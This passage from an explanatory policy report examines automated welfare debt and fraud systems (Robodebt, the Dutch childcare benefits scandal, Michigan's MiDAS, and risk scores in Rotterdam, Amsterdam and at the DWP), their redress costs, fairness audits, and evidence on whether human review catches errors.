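| Benefit due | A$550 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,550 |

The worker owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of A$4,550. Averaging usually overstates people's income while on benefit, because they claim when they are earning little. It gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. His first reaction in 2017 was "they can't possibly have done that", according to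 ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

An average could reasonably have prompted an official to check the payslips. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the difference instead, and anyone who didn't supply enough information received a debt. The café worker would have to find old payslips, perhaps from a business that had closed, to prove that he had earned nothing in a particular fortnight, because the department did not have to prove that he had been paid. The department collected the debts by making deductions from later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts.

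Between 2015 and 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The warnings officials received

The government had early warning that Robodebt might be unlawful. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that income averaging might not fit legislation that called for actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 a memo told ministers that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the memo.

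The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging. It stated that officials would assess income as before and that no legislation was needed. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why his department's legal position had apparently reversed. Morrison has rejected the commission's criticism of him.

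The May 2015 budget included A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt. The commission described a pervasive sense of pressure among officials who knew the minister wanted savings.

Claimants who appealed often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt, but the scheme continued until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but nobody held the department accountable for the method, and it kept sending out debts calculated the same way.

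Other checks failed too. The commission found that officials had deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister then in charge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

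### What Robodebt saved and what it cost

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected saving over five years, whole package | A$1,700 million |
| Unlawful debts | at least A$1,763 million |
| Collected from recipients | A$751 million |
| Compensation in the 2021 settlement | A$112 million |
| Compensation and costs in the 2026 settlement | up to A$548.5 million |

The two settlements total up to A$660.5 million, on top of refunds of money that people should never have paid. The figure of about A$1.2 billion in headlines about the 2021 settlement also included refunds and cancelled debts. The table leaves out the cost of running the scheme, processing refunds and holding the Royal Commission.

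The settlement grew almost sixfold because new evidence came out. When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (The New Daily, 2021) quotes him as saying that, between a conspiracy and a stuff-up, "one should usually choose a stuff-up". The Royal Commission then published many thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

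Two members of the class action used the documents to reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office. This requires an official to know that an act is unlawful and will probably cause harm, or to be recklessly indifferent to those facts. Justice Beach thought the misfeasance claim was stronger from 2017 onwards, but the case settled, so no court has found any official liable. In 2021 the court had the power to hold the government accountable but lacked the evidence to do so.

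The administrators may spend up to A$60 million distributing A$475 million in compensation. They estimate a cost of A$56.9 million, or about A$490 for each of the roughly 116,000 people who had registered by March 2026. Many of those people will choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000. Others can submit evidence for a larger sum, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, and can expect payment by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death.

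People had to register to share in the new settlement, though not in the first one. One objector warned the court that many of those affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register. Even if the government had wronged everyone who registered, they would make up only about a quarter of the 433,000. The judge found the arrangement fair overall, and a claims process does avoid paying people who lost nothing. But any compensation left over goes back to the government, so the state again saves money when people don't answer a letter.

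### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare benefit through an agency that was then part of the tax authority. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) explains that these monthly payments are always advances and that the agency settles the final entitlement later. Parents therefore spend the money before they know whether they can keep it, and if the agency later decides that they were not entitled to it, they owe money for childcare they have already used.

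From 2013, a risk model scored applications, and officials checked those with high scores. The model treated people without Dutch nationality as riskier, a bias that auditors now look for in similar systems. Officials also suspected whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. A high score could start a check that ruined a parent, even though the score did not prove wrongdoing.

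The worst harm came from an all-or-nothing repayment rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit for the year. Suppose a mother received €10,000 towards a bill of €11,500 and could document only €1,300 of her €1,500 share. She had to repay the full €10,000, where a proportionate rule might have reclaimed a couple of hundred euros.

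The authority also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which made them ineligible for affordable repayment plans. It never told many of them which document was missing, so they could not correct the problem. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld the strict reading of the law until 2019. Parents who managed to appeal before then reached a reviewer who had the authority to help them, but the court's interpretation of the law prevented it.

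In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and criticised parliament, the courts, ministers and officials. The government resigned the next month. Sandra Palmen, one of the officials who warned about the injustice early on, is now the minister responsible for repairing it, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

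### Putting the Dutch decisions right

The repair has itself become a large welfare bureaucracy. Most of the figures below come from Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to MPs, and the number of applicants comes from NPO Radio 1.

| Dutch redress operation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | about 70,000 |
| Parents recognised as victims by the end of 2025 | 43,753 |
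| Parents refused at the quick first check but recognised later | 14,805 |
| Objections still waiting at the end of 2025 | 8,703 |
| Times a court ordered a decision by a set date | 17,937 |
| Times the agency missed that date | 14,083 |
| Spent by the end of 2025 | €6.9 billion |
| Expected total | €11.6 billion |

The expected total is about €265,000 per recognised parent, but most of it is not basic compensation. After a full assessment, a recognised parent receives about €40,400 on average. These payments and the flat €30,000 payments totalled just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. The operation also includes clearing debts, paying for further losses and running the assessments and appeals. Municipalities, which did not make the original decisions, will continue to support affected families until 2030.

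The state now has to pay for the staff time that the original checks saved, because the assessments require staff to read and redact individual files, which can run to more than a thousand pages. In 2025 the agency took an average of 91 days to supply a file, though this has since fallen to 45. The committee that advises on objections takes 21 weeks on average, although the law allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, or 18 with an extension. The agency missed 79% of the deadlines that courts set for it, even though parents can claim penalty payments when it is late.

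The quick first check wrongly turned away about a third of the parents whom the agency eventually recognised. There is also evidence of the opposite error. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, each of whom received €30,000 or more, which would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) attributes the estimate to seven people closely involved in the assessments. NRC also saw internal messages in which staff had warned of the problem, and reported that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

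If the estimate is right, nearly half of the recognised parents may not have been victims, so the redress bill somewhat overstates the damage. However, the state chose to accept more wrong payments after years of wrong refusals, and its generous flat payment spared genuine victims from having to prove every loss to an authority that had already disbelieved them.

The cost of the recovery operation may still rise. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask the government about the ruling. The operation is due to finish at the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably overrun and that each extra year would cost about €200 million.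 Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October that clarifies the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had strong financial reasons to look for fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state cut spending by US$3 billion after the 2008 crisis, while its unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

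The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which opened to claimants in October 2013. It wanted the software to make as many of the decisions in the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of a later appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Around the launch, the agency laid off roughly 400 people, about a third of its staff.

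*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Justia), a district court ruling in the same litigation, describes the process. The software flagged a claim as suspicious and sent the claimant a questionnaire. A logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules, used the answers to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud. The system then issued a notice and began collecting the money. The whole process could run without staff, though they could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire.

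Fraud requires intent, and the questionnaire was a poor way to establish it. One yes-or-no question asked claimants whether they had deliberately given false information to get benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the notice did not give the basis for the suspicion, so claimants did not know which fact to explain. MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims and sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Some questionnaires never went out. If a claimant did not reply, the system recorded fraud.

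The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By then MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it examined, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A larger state review later found a lower error rate. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency re-examined more than 62,000 fraud penalties and reversed about 44,000. Of the findings made by software alone, 85% were wrong. The error rate was 44% when staff had played some part, which is much lower but still far too high for accusations of fraud.

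The 62,000 were people who had not appealed. If the agency had taken their silence as acceptance, about 44,000 wrong findings would have stood. Some could not have appealed in time. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014 and that appeals upheld fraud findings in only 8% of cases.

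Michigan claimants accused of unemployment fraud lost wages, tax refunds and sometimes their homes. They sued in 2015, and lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The claimants alleged that the state took their money without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The state announced a US$20 million settlement in 2022, and a court approved it in January 2024. It covered only about 3,000 people, an average of some US$6,700 each.

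### Why the redress bills differ so much

| | People affected | Redress | Redress per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 433,000 wrongly charged | Up to A$660.5 million, plus refunds | About A$1,500, plus refunds |
| Netherlands | 43,753 recognised | About €11.6 billion | About €265,000 |
| Michigan | About 44,000 reversed findings | US$40.8 million, including refunds | About US$930 |

Michigan and the Netherlands wronged similar numbers of people, but the Dutch bill is hundreds of times larger. Dutch families often faced bigger debts, and the Dutch total includes far more kinds of help. But the harm to individuals differed much less than the bills did, since some people in Michigan lost their homes to foreclosure. The amounts depend heavily on what courts and politicians in each place made the government pay.

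The amount Michigan paid therefore leaves out much of the cost of the wrong decisions. An agency that looked only at its legal liabilities might conclude that a system like MiDAS was a tolerable risk. Dutch spending is a better guide to what repair costs when a government takes it seriously, though it includes the cost of delays and wrong payments that a better-run scheme would avoid.

### How a suspicion became a debt

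All three governments had enough evidence to justify a question. An average suggested that someone might have earned more than they reported, a gap in the paperwork suggested that a parent might not have paid their share, and a mismatch in the records suggested that a claimant might have hidden something. The agencies then treated the suspicion as proof unless the person could refute it.

| | What officials or software inferred | What happened without an adequate answer | What the person often did not know |
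|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yearly income shows what someone earned each fortnight | The average became a debt | That the figure came from averaging |
| Dutch childcare benefit | A gap in the evidence means no entitlement | The parent owed the whole year's benefit | Which document was missing |
| MiDAS | A suspicious record points to deliberate fraud | The software recorded fraud | What had caused the suspicion |

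Treating silence as an admission does not make weak evidence any stronger. Suppose that software flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 really owe money, and that 40% of each group don't reply to the agency's letter. Of the 400 people who don't reply, 120 owe money and 280 don't. If the agency charges all 400, 70% of the debts are false, the same share as among everyone flagged. Silence would count as evidence only if people who owed money were more likely to stay silent than people who didn't. People also stay silent because they have moved, fallen ill or left the benefits system, and some may give up because they can't tell from the letter what they have supposedly done wrong.

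The lack of reasons made this worse. A claimant who knew the department had averaged his income could have replied with one bank statement showing a fortnight without wages. Without that information, he might send papers that didn't settle the matter and appear to have failed to explain himself.

A human check would have cost little compared with the losses. If an official earning A$60 an hour had spent two hours on each of the 433,000 Robodebt cases, the checks would have cost about A$52 million, less than the A$60 million that the administrators may now spend distributing compensation. Even a full day on each case would have cost about a third of the two settlements. But proper checks would also have cancelled many of the debts, and much of the A$1.7 billion that the government expected to save was to come from those mistaken debts.

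A council can test for this before it starts by having an official check a random sample of a few hundred flagged cases against real evidence, to estimate what share of the debts would be genuine. If only 30% are, 70% of the projected income would come from people who owe nothing.

### Child benefit and the missing return flights

Governments still make this mistake without sophisticated software. In 2025 Britain's tax department, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records seemed to show they had left the country and not returned. Some had come home by a different route, such as through Dublin, and others had booked a trip but never travelled.

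HMRC could reasonably question parents whose travel records showed no return flight, but it stopped their payments before asking them to prove that they still lived in Britain. Many of them did still live there. After protests, HMRC apologised and began giving families a month to reply before stopping payments. The travel records were no more reliable, but fewer families would lose money while HMRC checked. An official could have cleared many of them without sending a letter by looking for recent British wages in HMRC's own tax records.

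### Bad policy or bad technology

There is a good case that these were failures of policy and law, and that technology had little to do with them. Better software would not have made any of these rules lawful. A clerk could have averaged a year's income on paper, and the debt would have been just as unlawful. Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule by hand, and judges approved it. The Royal Commission mostly blamed people, and Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

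However, software made it practical to apply the bad rules on such a scale. Officials had used averaging before, but the commission found that they had never used it the way the new scheme did. When an official has to open each file, staff time limits the number of mistakes, and some staff will notice that the debts look wrong. Automation removed both checks. In Michigan, some of the faults were plainly technical, since the system failed to send questionnaires and then treated the lack of an answer as fraud.

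These cases show how agencies behaved when they had cheap, doubtful evidence and a savings target that depended on acting on it, and that lesson applies to modern AI. The error rates don't carry over. MiDAS was wrong in 85% or 93% of cases, but that isn't evidence of how well a language model reads a payslip. Only the Dutch system used a model that learned from data, and it chose whom to check rather than how much they owed. An AI system that was right about 80% of the claims it flagged would be far better than MiDAS, but an agency that automatically charged everyone it flagged would still wrong one person in five.

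In one respect, modern AI could make such failures harder to stop. Robodebt applied the same faulty formula to everyone, so Whiteford could explain the error in a few sentences, and one class action could cover hundreds of thousands of people. A language model may misread one person's bank statement and read the next one correctly. Each victim then looks like an isolated case, and lawyers may struggle to show that the same fault harmed them all. An agency could find the pattern by checking a large random sample of decisions, but claimants see only their own files.

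AI could also remove a reason for relying on weak evidence. Officials used yearly averages partly because collecting fortnightly payslips from hundreds of thousands of people was slow and expensive. A language model can extract pay dates and amounts from documents in seconds, and an official can check the few that matter. The café worker's bank statement would show 13 fortnights without wages, and the case would close without a debt. This would help only if the agency used the tool to look for evidence in the claimant's favour as well as against them, and accepted that its projected savings would shrink.

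Claimants now have AI tools too, and the surge in benefit cases in German courts shows how much easier it has become to write an objection. In Michigan, more than 62,000 people accepted a fraud penalty without appealing, and the agency did not discover until 2017 that most of the penalties were wrong. If half of those people had used a chatbot to draft an appeal, the agency would have had to defend over 30,000 findings for which, as Carr reports, it had no evidence.

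## Audits of risk scores and tests of human review

Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong only after the system had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. An agency can find errors earlier if it audits its risk score by comparing the score's flags with the results of careful checks for each group of people. It can also test the officials who review flagged cases by measuring how many of the system's errors they catch.

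### False positives and fairness

A false positive is a person with a sound claim whom the score flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of people with sound claims whom it flags. Suppose a council scores two groups of 1,000 claimants, and serious errors are twice as common in group B as in group A, perhaps because people in group B change jobs more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
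| Claims with a serious error | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty claims flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Sound claims flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 50 of 900, or 5.6% | 100 of 800, or 12.5% |

By one standard, this score treats the groups equally. In each group, half of the flags are wrong, so a flag is equally reliable in both, and the score finds half of the faulty claims. But among people with sound claims, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group A.

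The council could aim for equal false-positive rates instead. It would have to cut the wrong flags in group B from 100 to 44. If it still found 100 faulty claims there, 31% of the flags in group B would be wrong, compared with 50% in group A. Members of group A could then complain that the council investigates them on weaker evidence.

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If a share *p* of a group has faulty claims, the score finds a share *r* of those, and a share *w* of its flags are wrong, then

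false-positive rate = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × *w* / (1 − *w*)

If *r* and *w* are the same in both groups and *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags a sound claim. If only 10% of the flags were wrong, the two rates would fall to 0.6% and 1.4%, which are still unequal but would harm far fewer people. Even a perfect score would flag group B twice as often, so it would fail statistical parity, which requires checking every group at the same rate.

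Councils estimate *p* from past investigations because nobody observes it directly. If officials checked group B's claims more thoroughly, they will have found more errors there.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it had investigators check about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, took nearly two years to obtain the model through freedom of information requests and negotiation. Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities it approached that handed over the trained model as well as the code. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally left real records, without names, in the source code of some charts it sent.

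The journalists could therefore test the model by scoring two copies of the records that differed in only one characteristic. If everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other, any difference in scores came from gender alone. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be put in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as fluent speakers. The model flagged more than five times as many people when every record described a migrant mother as when every record described a single Dutch man.

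Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7. Changing everyone's record to show one child produced a ratio of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as past relationships.

The model also wasn't very good at finding fraud. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, sometimes by mistake. If the improvement applies to that rate, about 31% of the people the model selected had broken a rule, so nearly 700 of every 1,000 investigations were of people who hadn't. Age affected the score more than any other factor, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

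Lighthouse Reports did not get the results of past investigations, so it could show whom the model flagged more often but not whom it flagged wrongly. The audit can't rule out that some of the groups with high scores did break the rules more often. Rotterdam had the results and could have checked whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often. Its code included a test for over-represented groups, but its staff did not use it. The city says it suspended the model after other internal assessments uncovered bias that the city could not remove.

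### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

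Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents in January 2023, and this time the city complied at once. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, this arrangement is a practical way for outsiders to audit a score without seeing anyone's file.

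The table converts the published percentages for the first version of the model into numbers of people.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| False-positive rate | 26% | 44% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the one in the third row suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged (the second row) because it wanted the burden of pointless investigations to fall evenly across the two groups. The percentages imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

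The data scientists reweighted the training data to remove the bias. Among past cases with real problems, they gave people with non-Western nationalities less weight and people with Western nationalities more. They did the opposite among cases without problems. The gap nearly vanished, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The City of Amsterdam wrote in the Dutch public register of government algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

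In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying applications that deserved a flag. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023.

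The model probably flagged too many applicants because half of the cases in its training data had problems, so it overestimated how common they were. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the 1,600 applicants, half of whom were women, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one pilot in five. A city needs far more cases than this to measure bias in live use, and a small council may never have enough.

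Reweighting also shifted bias from some groups to others. The gap in the share of wrong flags grew between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and between full-time parents and everyone else, a comparison the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. They are at a given level of accuracy, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

Amsterdam's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the experiment from the start. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but the council gave up on the project more than a year before the pilot.

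The city estimates that it spent about €535,000. The spending produced no savings, but it is very little compared with the cost of repairing the damage from the childcare benefits scandal. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. It has returned to relying on its caseworkers, and its promised report on human bias has been delayed several times.

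### Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a risk score on a much larger scale. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 a machine-learning model has scored these requests, and officials review the ones it rates as high risk. The department's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers 2024–25, when DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

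The department compares how often the model refers each group with how often those referrals are correct. A referral counts as correct if an official then refuses the advance. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
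| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are bad by any standard, because the model refers them nearly three times as often and is right much less often. Whether the model treats non-UK nationals worse than UK nationals depends on the measure. Their referrals are about as likely to be correct, but the model refers them at more than twice the rate, so it also wrongly refers them at more than twice the rate. Amsterdam chose the rate of wrong referrals as its measure. The department decided to retrain the model but keep it running.

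Leaving nationality out of the model wouldn't necessarily help, because other characteristics of a claim can still go together with nationality, as language did with origin in Rotterdam. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the watchdog, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry without further action after the department assured it that nationality is not a risk factor.

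Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could measure, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about things like ethnicity. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, an internal analysis from February 2024 had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and the public learned of it through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity.

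The department's review process is better than its data. Officials don't see the risk rating or know whether the model referred a case, so they can't simply defer to the score. Some of the cases they receive are low-risk ones chosen at random, which also lets the department estimate what the model misses. The department finds fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's referrals as in a random sample. Legitimate claimants whom the model refers typically wait one extra day for their money.

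The financial return is small. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department wouldn't say whether that exceeded the model's cost, but it says other controls prevented much more fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review.

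Outside pressure also forced changes elsewhere. In Sweden, an audit by Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the social insurance agency's model wrongly flagged women, migrants, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency stopped using the model after the data protection authority opened an inquiry. France's family benefits agency refused to publish the code of its current score until January 2026, when campaigners were already challenging it in court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the agency had recognised discriminatory effects in its own 2025 study.

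### Do officials follow the computer?

Agencies usually answer such findings by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which is a safeguard only if that person catches errors. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a system's output despite signs that it is wrong. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc added "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

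*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

| Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when the advice fitted an ethnic stereotype? |
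|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

These results are more reassuring about algorithms than about human review. People did not trust the algorithm more than an expert, but they may have trusted both too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants avoided the stereotype because the childcare benefits scandal had just drawn public attention to discrimination. If so, the effect may not last. Participants also had no queue of cases and no manager to answer to.

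From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a short interview at a computer, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. Clerks had little time to consider each case, worried about what their supervisors would think and tended to regard the software as objective. The government abolished the profiles in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of their legal basis.

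A low override rate can't by itself prove that clerks were careless, since the software might have been right. But it does limit how many errors they could have corrected. If the profile was wrong for 5% of people, clerks corrected at most 12% of the errors. An agency therefore needs to know the error rate as well as the override rate to judge how well clerks review the software's decisions.

### Ben Green's objection

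In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that research gives little reason to think people can do what the policies ask, such as spotting a faulty prediction and knowing when to overrule it. In his view, requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for their failures to officials who never had a realistic chance of preventing them. Social workers who have to catch errors in AI-written care notes are in a similar position.

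Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its form of oversight works, and submit both arguments for democratic approval before it starts using the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that software should decide alone.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault temporarily caused the system to show some wrong risk scores to staff who screened calls about children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the family's records and what the caller told them. In the child protection trials in Colorado and Northampton County, officials who could see a score also achieved better outcomes for children than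 officials who couldn't.

These findings come from trained specialists who had their own evidence, so they don't show that merely requiring human review is enough. A benefits clerk who sees a number and an "approve" button has neither the training nor the evidence. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers responded to bad scores by changing the input data. That may have protected some families, but it leaves false data in the records and no override in the log, so the agency doesn't learn about the fault.

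Another reply is that review has value even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because a claimant can question a person and hold them responsible. An ethics group at Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, said that officials' freedom to intervene was central to the use of the agency's score. But that value also depends on officials knowing the case and being able to change the result. Despite both replies, Green is therefore still right to demand evidence, although he seems too doubtful that reviewers can ever meet that demand.

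### Reviewing a language model's advice

Language models make review harder because they give reasons along with the answer. In Colorado and Los Angeles, caseworkers improved some of the drafts they received but were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received error-free advice.

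All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone didn't protect them. The trial has no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. The trial is also small, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Reviewers of those models will have fewer errors to correct, but also less reason to keep looking for them.

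Published tests of AI agents offer councils little help. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on such tests, looking for realistic public-sector tasks that form part of a whole process and for results that include cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all of these criteria, so a council that wants to know how an agent treats its claimants has to test it on its own cases.

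### What a working review needs

A reviewer needs time to open the file and evidence that didn't come from the system, such as the original bank statement. The reviewer also needs authority in practice, which means that overruling the system takes no more effort than agreeing with it and that managers don't treat overrides as a problem.

The agency then has to measure whether the review works. It can have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output, to estimate the system's error rate. It can also plant test cases with known errors in the ordinary queue, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scanners. Reviewers should know that such cases exist but not which ones, and the cases must not be able to trigger a real payment or letter.

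Suppose a council decides 20,000 claims a year. Deciding 400 of them from scratch, at £50 each, would cost £20,000 and measure an error rate of 13% to within about three points either way. Having reviewers check 200 planted cases, at half an hour each and £20 an hour for staff time, would cost another £2,000 and measure the share of errors they catch to within about six or seven points. Spread over all 20,000 claims, the two tests would cost £1.10 per claim, plus the time to prepare the planted cases.

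### What review does to the saving

In the earlier example of benefit decisions, processing a claim cost £50 with an official and £15 with the software, a saving of £35. At £20 an hour, 105 minutes of review would use up the saving. The software was wrong 13% of the time, and each error cost £400. The table adds invented figures for how many errors a review of a given length catches. The last column assumes, as before, that a third of the people wronged appeal and win.

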